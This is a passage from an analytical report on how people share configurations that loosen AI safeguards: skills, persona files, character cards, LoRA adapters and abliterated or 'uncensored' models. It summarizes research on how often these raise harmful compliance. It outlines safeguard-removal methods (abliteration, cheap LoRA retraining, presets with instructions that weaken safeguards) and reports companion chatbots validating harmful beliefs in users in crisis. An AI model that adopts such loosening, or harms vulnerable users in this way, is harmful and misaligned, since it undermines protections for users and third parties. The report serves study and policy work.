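Inside a company or school, sharing is simpler. When someone uploads a skill to ChatGPT, OpenAI scans it first. Most skills become available immediately. Some get the label "Needs Review", and the user has to look at additional information before using them. Skills that appear risky get the label "Blocked" and do not run. The owner can then share the skill with named people, groups or the whole workspace.

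OpenAI similarly lets owners share workspace plugins with invited people, with anyone in the workspace who has the link, or through the workspace directory. None of these options reaches the general public, whereas a GPT's public link did.

Workspaces also keep some of the records that could show whether a shared skill began as a personal one. The administrators' page lists each skill's owner, creation date, number of users and uses over the past 30 days, along with who has access. These records cover only workplace skills, and people have good reasons not to store an unlocked configuration under their own name at work.

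Google leaves more of the judgement to the recipient. According to Siddiqui, the owner shares a skill from the Gemini website and lets each recipient view or edit it. The recipient gets an email, reviews the skill and installs it. However, files attached from Google Drive or Gemini Notebook update in real time, so the material a skill uses can change after the review. The owner has to grant access to Drive files separately, which gives the recipient another chance to notice them. In OpenAI's public directory, a changed reference file would need a new package and a new check.

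Plugins can also spread through code repositories. OpenAI lets people distribute plugins for Codex, its coding agent, through a *marketplace*, a catalogue file kept in a repository. Workspace administrators can import a marketplace from a public or private GitHub repository, update it with a daily sync, and set plugins to install automatically for everyone in the workspace. An outside maintainer's change could therefore reach a whole company within about a day, unless a later check stops it. The administrator who picks the repository is responsible for much of the vetting that the review team does for the public directory.

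OpenAI's public plugin directory does not accept plugins with *lifecycle hooks*, which run at set points in an agent's work. OpenAI tells developers whose plugins depend on these hooks to have users install the plugins manually in the Codex desktop app. This keeps a riskier type of plugin out of the directory, but people who want one get it with less checking.

### Skills that attack their user and skills that loosen safeguards

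Open registries list skills from many makers and may display the results of outside security audits. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *plugin-creator* (2026), an audit on the registry skills.sh, examines a skill that helps people build plugins. The auditor noted that the skill runs a small program on the user's computer, checked where it creates folders and writes files, considered what it does with text the user enters, and passed it as safe.

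These are the right things to examine if the danger is that a skill will attack the person who installs it, for example by stealing passwords or deleting files. But a skill that loosens safeguards may consist only of text. It can make the assistant more willing to help with requests it should refuse, without running a program or touching any files. An audit of commands and file access could be done correctly and still approve it.

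The two dangers also differ in who has a reason to report them. The victim of a password-stealing skill will report it. Someone who installs an unlocking skill on purpose got what they wanted, and the people its output might harm will probably never learn that the skill exists. A registry that depends on user reports should therefore find attacks on users more easily than unlocked configurations.

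A count of "malicious skills" on a registry is of little use for measuring unlocking unless it separates skills that unlock the model from skills that steal from the user. The useful figure for unlocking would be how much more harmful help the model gives with the skill than without it. The same skill can also do both. People looking for a forbidden skill are easy targets for theft because they expect unusual instructions and may be reluctant to report what happened.

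### Persona files and exported memory

Some AI agents, assistants that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, take their character from a text file. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, uses a file called SOUL.md for its personality, tone and boundaries. Unlike a skill, which loads when a task requires it, a persona file applies in every session, so one that loosens the model's restrictions can affect any request the user makes.

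A person who copies somebody else's persona file gets the standing character it describes, but not the first owner's model or memories, which OpenClaw keeps in separate files. The new user places the file in the agent's folder, so no company has to accept it first. If the agent relies on a hosted model, that model's training and its provider's filters still apply.

Exported memory usually goes from one company's assistant to another's. The exported text could carry loosened behaviour through an explicit request, such as an instruction to leave out warnings, or through facts that make a harmful request look innocent. Claude may lose some of those facts on import, since it can drop personal details unrelated to work, but Anthropic attributes this to Claude's focus on work and doesn't present it as a check for unlocked behaviour.

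Guo and colleagues found that memories raised compliance in models from different developers, so the effect could plausibly carry over to a new assistant. But its size varied a great deal between models, so a memory that made the old assistant more compliant might barely affect the new one. The researchers did not test moving a memory between services, and an import tool may shorten or reword the text. A direct test would compare how much the memory raises compliance in each assistant. Repeating the test with a stranger's account as the destination would show whether the memory still has an effect when the facts in it are about someone else.

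## Character platforms and downloadable characters

On character platforms, such as Character.AI, the best known, users write characters and chat with those written by others. A stranger can talk to an invented character as easily as its maker can, but has little use for facts from another person's life. These characters are written to play a part, whereas an agent's persona file shapes an assistant that works for its owner. Researchers have collected more than five million characters from Character.AI alone.

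### How a character works

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie et al., 2026) describes two ways to give a model a persona. A developer can train the model to play the character, which gives a more faithful performance but takes a lot of data and computing power. Or somebody can write a description of the character, which the platform gives the model to read before the conversation. Character.AI uses written descriptions, so its users can make characters quickly and without technical knowledge.

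Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, which is the character's opening message, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). Creators can add a description and a much longer definition. But *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) found that only a third of the characters in its sample had descriptions and 4% had definitions, although some creators may have hidden theirs. One of the most used characters on the site, a villain from the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, greets visitors with "Bow down before me, you fool." The model has to supply whatever the creator has not written about him, and its training data may include text about the series.

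The same character can behave differently on different models. A model that knows the series a villain comes from will play the villain convincingly, while one that doesn't will invent details. When a scene turns violent, a strict model may step out of character and refuse, while a permissive one carries on. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) notes that some platforms let users choose the model and adjust its settings, so two people who open the same listing may be talking to different models.

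Character.AI users can chat with a character but can't download it. Some other sites also let visitors download a character card. According to Graphika, a card is usually a JSON file (structured text) or a PNG image with the text stored inside it, and people load it into a separate chat program. Some of these programs have no model of their own, so the user connects them to a commercial model through an account with its developer, or to an open model running at home, which someone may have modified so that it rarely refuses requests. The user can also add a lorebook (a collection of background facts) and a preset (saved instructions and settings for the model).

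The card is thus only one part of the configuration that runs, and its creator does not control the rest. Some creators therefore recommend particular models in their descriptions. Members of one forum rank each new model by how well it handles role-play.

When a site removes a card, people who downloaded it can still use their copies. Some of the cards Graphika found also linked to outside pages with more cards to download, and those pages would stay up after the site removed its own listing.

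People can copy characters that they can't download. Deng and colleagues wanted to study how people use Character.AI but could not record chats there, so they built a substitute. They took the public details of 500 popular characters from an independent directory, including names, descriptions and conversation starters. GPT-5 wrote the missing backstories and scenes, and GPT-4.1 played the characters. All 102 participants had used such chatbots before, and after a week 93 of them rated the experience as at least as good as they had expected. This shows that a public listing holds enough for somebody to build a usable substitute on another model, but not that the copies behaved like the originals, because participants did not compare the two.

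### What people make on Character.AI

Most characters on Character.AI appear to be ordinary fiction. Lee and Joseph crawled the site from July 2024 to January 2025, starting with creators featured on the homepage and then the users those creators followed. They took up to five random characters from each user, about 3.0 million in total. Of these, 2.1 million had English greetings long enough to analyse. A quarter came from existing fictional worlds or fan communities by a cautious count, and 54% by a looser one. Anime and other animated series attracted the most use, followed by video games.

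Common storylines included school crushes, arranged marriages and inattentive boyfriends. Some characters acted as therapists, and others let users rehearse coming out as transgender. Lee and Joseph conclude that the large majority of the site is fairly harmless fan fiction of a kind that has long existed elsewhere. They studied what creators wrote, not the chats that followed, so they can't say how often a harmless greeting led to a harmful conversation.

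Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators between April and August 2025. They then examined 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters and 1,000 chosen at random.

| What the creator wrote | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |
| Unequal power in the relationship | 26% | 16% |
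| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Jealous or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |

These categories are broad enough that a secret crush counted as intimate, and a character could count as violent for having a job in the mafia. The researchers found that the violent descriptions were not overly graphic. Conflict was more common among the popular characters, as it might be among popular novels. None of these features makes a character an unlocked configuration, because a gangster in a romance can threaten people without the model giving anyone real help with a crime.

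Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums about the site to find out what users wanted. People described two main uses, intimate role-play and making up stories. Some wrote with a character to get past writer's block, and others practised for situations that upset them in real life. A small group complained that characters turned sexual when nobody had asked for it, even in stories about families. Complaints about too much restriction were far more common, often about filters that stopped a scene at a kiss or a cuddle. People who post on Reddit may be unusually keen or unusually annoyed, so the posts are better evidence of what users care about than of how many users care about it.

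Character.AI makes new characters public by default, so many public characters may have been written for private use by people who didn't change the setting. The typical character may also have had hardly any users besides its creator. In Lee and Joseph's collection, the median character had 373 interactions and one like, while 1.6% of the characters accounted for over 80% of all interactions. Lee and Joseph treat an interaction as a chat, but Kieserman and colleagues treat it as a message. If it is a message, a creator could reach 373 alone in a few evenings.

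Other characters were clearly made for an audience. Some creators used a character's greeting to take requests for new characters or advertise their social media accounts. The ten most followed users had each made between 100 and 700 characters. Neither study had data on private characters or on whether a character's creator was at first its only user.

### Graphika's search for harmful characters

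Graphika's analysts used keywords for sexualized minors, eating disorders and self-harm, and hateful or violent extremism to search five major platforms for characters active on January 31, 2025. To learn about the characters' creators, they collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums and read discussions on 4chan and public Discord servers.

Graphika found over 10,000 characters labelled as sexualized minors or as taking part in role-play that sexualizes minors. Well over nine in ten were on one card-sharing site, where 7,140 were labelled as sexualized girls and around 4,000 had other labels of this kind. It reports "over 100" for the other four platforms but doesn't make clear whether that is the total or the number on each.

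The actual difference between the sites is probably smaller than that. As with GPTs, a search of listings misses whatever creators disguise, and they have more reason to disguise characters on a site that removes such characters. Graphika found that some creators did this. The number of listings is also a poor guide to how much people use the characters. Graphika's examples from the card-sharing site had between about 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, but one on another platform had 4.5 million. Graphika picked these examples by hand, so they may be far from typical, and the card-sharing site's counters would miss anyone who ran a downloaded card at home. Still, these examples had much larger audiences than most of the rule-breaking GPTs that Shen and colleagues found.

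The analysts did not chat with any of the sexualized-minor characters, so their count is based only on labels and descriptions. Some models might refuse to play these characters. Users' comments suggest that other models did, but the survey can't show how often.

Graphika's researchers chatted with some of the eating-disorder characters, which encouraged harmful behaviour. But they also found it easy to get similar replies from general-purpose chatbots, so the characters may have added little to what the plain models would do. Graphika doesn't report how often either produced such replies.

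Extremist characters were rare, with no more than 50 on any platform out of tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made characters. Graphika attributes many of the extremist characters to individuals acting on their own, whereas communities helped create the other harmful types. Those individuals may still have intended their characters for the public, so this does not show that the extremist characters began as private ones.

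Some of the cards and presets Graphika found contained instructions meant to weaken a model's safeguards. Graphika did not measure how often these instructions worked.

### Persona, model or filter

Wei and colleagues tested the 100 most popular characters and another 100 chosen at random on each of 16 platforms. They divided 5,000 questions among the characters in each group, 50 per character. The questions came from an existing safety test and covered 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, illegal activity and toxic language. The researchers did not add jailbreaks. A model built to judge safety then rated the answers.

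On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe. The rate ranged from just under 39% on the safest platform to 80% on the least safe. Ten general-purpose models without a persona averaged 17.7%, and none reached 25%. The researchers did not count sexual answers against characters that were allowed to give them, which made little difference to the overall result.

The plain models were not necessarily the ones the platforms used, so the gap of 47 percentage points does not measure an increase over the base model. Many platforms run models that they or others have retrained to stay in character and to allow sexual content. That retraining may have weakened the safeguards before any user wrote a character. An insult from a villain could also count as unsafe, which makes the overall rate sound worse than it is. But some of the highest rates were for illegal activity and security threats, at around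 80% on the typical platform, so insults can't account for the whole rate.

A character's written persona had some effect on its safety. Villains and members of criminal groups gave unsafe answers at least 15 percentage points more often than the average character on their platform, while humble, optimistic or diplomatic characters did so about 10 points less often. Each character was asked only 50 questions, so individual scores are imprecise, but the pattern across groups is clear. A program that used a character's traits, popularity and adult-content label could identify the less safe characters fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.81. That test excluded characters with middling safety scores, which are the hardest to classify.

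These differences are too small to explain the whole gap. Lowering the average platform's rate by 10 points would still leave it at about 55%, three times the average for the plain models. So even without any villain characters, the platforms would probably remain much less safe than a general-purpose chatbot. Playing any character, even a kind one, may make a model less careful. The study can't rule this out because it has no results for the platforms' own models without a persona.

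Filters often failed too. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions on that subject. Platforms may have a commercial reason not to make their characters safer, since popular characters gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight of these.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the persona from the model in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They tested three Character.AI characters, all on the site's default model, along with the companion app Replika and four general-purpose chatbots. Another model played six people in a suicidal crisis, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each chatbot had 120 conversations of 20 turns, and a judging model marked harmful behaviour, such as discouraging human contact or validating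 harmful beliefs. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

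A bully, a friend and a therapist on the same model all did badly, with scores that differed by only 7.5 points, which may be chance. The four general-purpose chatbots differed by more than 70 points, and Grok did nearly as badly as the characters without having one. This suggests that the underlying product matters much more than what a user writes on top of it. However, all three characters scored close to the maximum, which left little room to detect a persona making things worse. Three characters are also a very small sample from a site with millions.

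The researchers say their data cannot separate the effects of training, hidden instructions, product design and other controls. They also relied on a single judge, GPT-5.4, which might favour a model from the same developer.

Replika is a useful comparison because each user has their own companion instead of choosing one from a public catalogue. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested it with nine simulated users, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress. They judged 15.2% of its 1,674 replies harmful, so a companion can be harmful even when no stranger configured it. This percentage is not directly comparable to the 76.7% in the table, which counts whole conversations instead of single replies. In many of the harmful exchanges, Replika agreed with or normalized what the user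 had said.

Harmful content also varies with the person chatting. Deng and colleagues let their 102 participants use the copied characters for a week and followed them for another week. All participants had the same model and the same choice of characters. Harmful content was less predictable, both in when it appeared and in how long it lasted, among participants who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety. A test that puts fixed questions to a character in a new chat would not detect this difference.

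A direct test of what a card adds would run the same cards on several models, with each platform's filters on and off, and measure how much loosened behaviour increases over the base model. The studies so far suggest that when someone opens a typical character on a hosted platform, most of the loosened behaviour comes from the platform. If so, a person who downloads that character's card and runs it on a strict model avoids much of the risk, unless the card or preset contains instructions that work against that model's safeguards.

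### Character.AI's rules, lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI checks what creators write and filters what characters reply. Kieserman and colleagues found a basic keyword check for slurs and profanity on creators' text, but they found a character whose description should have failed any reasonable check. They reported the character to the company, but it was still online several months later.

The company did more to restrict replies, adding filters over several years that reduced sexual content. Users noticed, and Graphika found that one of the main themes in the Reddit posts it collected was recommending less restricted platforms. So stricter filters on one platform may send some users to another, though nobody has measured how many.

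The lawsuits were about harm to young users. One, which became widely known in October 2024, alleged that Character.AI was at fault in the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Lee and Joseph write that the chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The character appeared to be ordinary fan fiction, so a search for unlocked characters would probably not have flagged it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions several suits by families who claimed that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

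Character.AI's largest change was to restrict minors. It had accepted users from age 13, or 16 in Europe. According to Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, the company announced the restrictions in late October 2025 and stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with characters on November 25. They had studied 4,172 users in the platform's official Discord community and found that half were aged 13 to 17 and 59% made their own characters, so the new rule affected many of the site's keenest users and creators.

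The rule changed who could chat but did not require characters to behave differently with adults. Liao and colleagues ran their tests in mid-2026, months after the rule took effect, and still found high rates of harm. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm.

Character.AI can enforce a rule like the age limit because all chats run on its service. A site that offers card downloads can check ages, remove cards and filter the chats it hosts. Graphika says most character platforms take some measures against harmful content. But none of these controls apply once a visitor runs the card in another program.

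On October 12, 2026, Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while a court oversees its debts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. The company had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction with a starting bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The court filing does not establish that the allegations in the lawsuits against the company are true.

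The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would stay online during the sale process but would close if no suitable buyer came forward. Closing it would take millions of harmless characters offline along with any harmful ones. Their creators, or anyone else who had copied the public descriptions, could rebuild them elsewhere from the saved text.

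## Adapters and modified language models on public repositories

People who run open models on their own machines can also change the weights and share the result as an adapter or a complete modified model. These are files of numbers, so the recipient has to run them to find out what they do, whereas a character card or a skill can be read before it is used.

### How a LoRA adapter works

A language model computes mostly by multiplying numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Ordinary retraining can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method called low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

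If *W* is an original matrix and *B* and *A* are the two small ones, the adapted model uses

*W′ = W + BA*

*B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the model can add it to *W*. The *rank* is the number of columns in *B*, which equals the number of rows in *A*. At rank 1, *B* might be the column (1, 2, 0) and *A* the row (3, 0, 1). Their product is a grid with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), so six stored numbers describe nine changes, but every row has to be a multiple of (3, 0, 1). A higher rank allows more varied changes but takes more storage.

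The saving grows with the size of the matrix. An adapter of rank *r* needs *r* × (rows + columns) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, at rank 8:

- *B* and *A* together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers.
- *W* holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.

The adapter therefore needs about 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix it changes. A model has many such matrices, and adapting 64 of them this way would take about 4.2 million numbers, or 17 MB at four bytes each, which is small enough to email. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 GB even at two bytes per weight, over 800 times as much.

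An adapter normally needs the base model its maker used, because *BA* records only a difference from *W*. It can't run on a model whose matrices have different dimensions. It will run on another model whose dimensions match, but the result is unpredictable because training fitted its changes to different weights.

The owner can avoid this problem by merging the adapter, which means calculating *W + BA* once and saving the result in place of *W*. *DAgent* (2025), a paper on an AI agent for data analysis, notes that a trained adapter can be either merged or used as a separate plug-in. A merged model runs without the original and adds no delay, but it is as large as the original, and the recipient can't switch the adapter off. Someone who also has the original can subtract it to see which weights differ, but not what the differences do.

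Safeguards that come from training are part of *W* as well, so an adapter can offset them.

### Adapters trained for one person

Tan and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each user, a method they call OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User" (PEFT refers to training methods that need little compute, such as LoRA). They tested it on seven tasks, including predicting a person's product ratings and writing headlines the way a given author would. They also compared the adapters on a scale where 1 means that two adapters change the weights in the same direction. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.7, so part of what each adapter learned was probably about the task, not the person.

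The researchers trained each personal adapter on a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that they had already adapted to the task. An owner who wanted to give away one of these adapters would also have to send that version, because a recipient who loaded the adapter onto the original Llama 2 would have the wrong *W*.

Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, looked at what users could gain from each other's adapters. They put the cost of OPPU for rating products at about 20 minutes of training on one professional graphics card and 17 MB of storage per user. Their cheaper alternative works as follows:

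1. The researchers sort users into 50 groups with similar histories, and train an adapter for the most active user in each group.
2. They split each adapter into pieces, one pair of *B* and *A* for each layer of the model, and briefly train a selector that learns what kind of input suits the piece.
3. They run a new user's history through the model. At each layer, they pick the pieces whose selectors match best.
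4. They add up those pieces, giving more weight to better matches:

*new user's BA = w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + …*

The system does no training for the new user and stores only a list of pieces and their weights *w*. It used about 38 times less storage and 7 times less time than OPPU. The table shows results for two of the tasks, without the user's history in the prompt.

| Adapter | Movie tags guessed correctly | Average error in product ratings |
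|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 0.645 |
| Whole adapters from other users | 33.6% | 0.431 |
| Pieces from other users | 41.0% | 0.262 |
| The user's own | 46.3% | 0.262 |

For movie tagging, other users' whole adapters worked no better than using no adapter. They helped with product ratings, but much less than pieces of adapters did. An adapter that holds one person's taste may therefore be of limited use to a stranger, which would give people little reason to pass it on. An adapter that makes a model refuse less might transfer better, because a stranger can benefit from it without having the maker's taste.

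Nobody gave an adapter away in this experiment; the users came from an existing dataset, and the researchers treated them as having agreed to share. A company running such a system would keep more control than a host that offers downloads, because it could withdraw a harmful piece from the pool and every user whose list included it would lose it. *Personalized Pieces* warns that bias in one person's data could spread to others through the shared pool, and loosened safeguards might spread the same way.

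These two papers don't show whether personal adapters weaken refusals, because their tasks contain nothing that a model should refuse. This is worth testing, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training can make a model less safe even when users do not intend it. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* describes another design, FDLoRA, which gives each user one adapter for personal knowledge and a second for knowledge common to everyone. Testing that design could show which adapter changed the compliance rate.

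### Modified models on Hugging Face

Most public sharing of open language models happens on Hugging Face, which had over two million models in September 2025. Anyone can upload a model there to a *repository*, a public folder with files and a description. Some uploaders have modified their models to refuse fewer requests. They can train a model further on examples without refusals, or blend it with a model that already complies. Another method, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads a model to refuse.

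Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for 18 terms in model names, tags and descriptions. By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Most of the terms, such as "uncensored", are fairly clear labels. But "roleplay" also matches models trained to write in character with no attempt to remove refusals, and "unsafe" could match a description that only warns about unsafe answers. The search also missed modified models whose makers used none of the terms.

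Sokhansanj filtered out other kinds of model, such as image generators, but did not confirm that each remaining repository had weaker safeguards. The figure of 8,608 is therefore best read as a count of repositories whose labels suggest weaker safeguards. A later search by the security company 10a Labs, described in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), gives some idea of the error. It used a different keyword list and had GPT-5 sort the results, and GPT-5 rejected 30% of the repositories as false positives.

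Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 disallowed requests. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, discrimination and misinformation, and almost none used jailbreaks. GPT-5 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. Counting partial compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. An earlier version of the paper reported 74.1% for the modified models, according to 10a Labs.

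The gap of 60.8 percentage points is between 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 had their own base model among the five, so the gap doesn't measure how much modification increased compliance over the base model. One of the unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%, so a different choice of five could have moved the unmodified average by several points.

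The 20 modified models are also unlikely to be typical of the 8,608 repositories. The selection favoured large, recent models, and 18 of the 20 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. The results are therefore weak evidence about the role-play models that the search also found.

Some of the requests are not obviously harmful. One asks for a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese rules may forbid but a model elsewhere has no reason to refuse. The most worrying result is in the harmful instructions group, where compliance rose from practically zero to more than 75%.

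### Comparing modified models with the models they came from

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) made a better matched comparison. They took 12 models made by each of four methods and sent 55 harmful requests to each model and to its parent, the model its maker had started from. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases.

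| How the maker changed the model | Parent complied | Modified model complied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20.6% | 77.6% | 57.0 points |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% | 55.5 points |
| Blending with other models | 62.5% | 65.8% | 3.4 points |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% | −3.8 points |

An answer without a refusal phrase can still be useless, so Lin and colleagues also had two models rate how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Answers from abliterated models averaged over 4.3, compared with about 1.5 for the original models. The increases for abliteration and further training are close to the 60.8 points that Sokhansanj found with less suitable comparisons, so that figure was probably about right for models openly labelled as uncensored.

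Blending and compressing models barely increased their compliance because the parent models already complied with most requests. Compression stores weights with less precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. People who download a compressed copy get roughly the compliance that an earlier maker produced.

Removing safeguards is cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that used LoRA to remove most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. Makers of uncensored models also often use LoRA. Lin and colleagues found 562 such models whose descriptions gave the training method, and 492 of these used LoRA or a variant that needs less memory. Their figures do not show how many makers shared the adapter as a separate file and how many merged it into the model.

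### Counting models and their copies

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Some of that growth comes from a free tool, released in late 2025, that automates abliteration. 10a Labs found that the number of new uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before the tool's release to about 338 afterwards.

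There are fewer separate edits than listings because many listings are compressed copies. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for every original. If the abliterated listings had the same ratio of copies to originals, 6,000 of them would represent about 1,800 originals. This estimate is rough because people copy popular models more often.

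Lin and colleagues reached a much higher total, 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025, partly because their broader definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. They used a program that classified each model based on its description, listed parent models and training data. They then tested 84 of the models it identified, and all were uncensored. About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies.

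The most downloaded model on the list, with about 20 million downloads, was the original Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, which came without moderation. The top ten models had about 85 million downloads, nearly half the total for all 11,598. Several of these were early open models that their developers had released without safety training. They are not unlocked configurations, because they had no safeguards to remove. The total of well over a hundred million downloads is therefore accurate for uncensored models under this definition, but it is a poor measure of how often people downloaded modified ones.

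Sokhansanj's search gives a better idea of the audience for modified models, though it includes some role-play models. The repositories it found had a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts can exceed the number of users, because someone who runs a model on several machines may download it each time. They also leave out copies that people pass on privately.

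Five accounts supplied 60.6% of these downloads, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the 60% as the share from the top 5% of providers, but the results section gives it as the share from the top five accounts, which are under 0.5% of the total.) One account had 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads. Copying is similarly concentrated in 10a Labs' data, where three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies and only 24% of the people who made original models also published copies.

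10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability. That is probably right for popular models, but the number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4 per original. Other accounts had made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two. Many of these may have had no public copies, so removing the original could still make them publicly unavailable.

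People also copy models from Hugging Face to other sites. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, about a third, on at least one of five other sites, where the descriptions gave Hugging Face as the source. Removing such a model completely would require several hosts to delete their copies.

### What abliteration costs in ability

Abliteration can damage a model's other abilities because the same weights are used for many tasks. The damage to general knowledge can be small. A popular abliterated version of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights scored 83.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, compared with 84.4% for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

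The model did clearly worse on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% when it had to pick the one true answer, and from 58.3% to 51.4% on a version with several true answers. Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 research on refusals led to abliteration, saw a similar pattern in earlier models. The edit may make a model more agreeable in general, and so more likely to repeat popular false beliefs. Another possible explanation is that some of the questions are close to subjects on which models learn to be cautious.

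This single comparison can't show how much of the loss is due to abliteration in general, because the maker described the edit as crude and a more careful one might do less damage. But people do use this model, which has about 216,000 downloads. Someone who switched to it for frank medical information could be refused less often but also get more answers that repeat myths.

Sokhansanj writes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but tested them only on disallowed requests. In those tests, 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither.

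### How much of this is personalization

Abliteration is much the same edit whoever makes it, and the resulting model contains nothing of its maker's writing, history or taste. It is useful to anyone who wants fewer refusals, whereas an OPPU adapter is useful mainly to the person whose history it holds. Someone may abliterate a model for private use and upload it later, but the result would look just like one made for release.

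The pattern of publishing suggests that many of these models were made for other people from the start, rather than made for private use and shared later. According to 10a Labs, 22 accounts made 31% of the original uncensored models. One of the largest copying accounts takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions with people asking for particular models. A commercial AI service also commissioned an uncensored model from an established maker, and other accounts then published 73 copies of it.

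Occasional publishers seem more likely to have first made their models for private use. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model. These single-model producers account for about 640 models, or just under a fifth of the originals. Some may have made a model for themselves and uploaded it because others might like it. Others were probably trying out a tool or using Hugging Face as free storage.

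10a Labs also found 92 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for sexual role-play or storytelling with uncensored models. It describes them as small personal or niche-community projects, and they had few followers. They may well have been built for private use at first, but they are programs that run existing models, not personal adapters.

Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues, and 10a Labs do not describe any private adapter that later spread. They were not looking for one, so this is weak evidence that such cases are rare. A maker's account of why they trained an adapter would help identify such cases, particularly with dated private versions or training data from one person's chats. Researchers could start with the roughly 640 people who published only once, since they are few enough to contact individually.

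### Arguments for and against access

Safety researchers also use these models. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) examines how giving a model access to outside documents affects its safety. To compare models with and without trained refusals, the researchers took four small open models and downloaded a public abliterated version of each.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, said police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

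Many ordinary users seem to want fiction. Lin and colleagues found role-play with adult or dark themes in the descriptions of 3,446 models and offensive cybersecurity in 413. They count sexual role-play and storytelling among the "cybercriminal activities" in their study, although sexual fiction for adults is legal in many countries. Of the 52 websites they found running uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play sites hosted material about child sexual abuse, but the number of role-play models and sites is still a poor measure of cybercrime.

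The developer of the abliteration tool told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that giving unrestricted models only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". This argument is stronger for political and sexual subjects, where people reasonably disagree about what a model should write, than for instructions that help someone hurt another person. Abliteration doesn't separate these kinds of requests, so a novelist who wants violent scenes gets a model that is also more willing to help with fraud.

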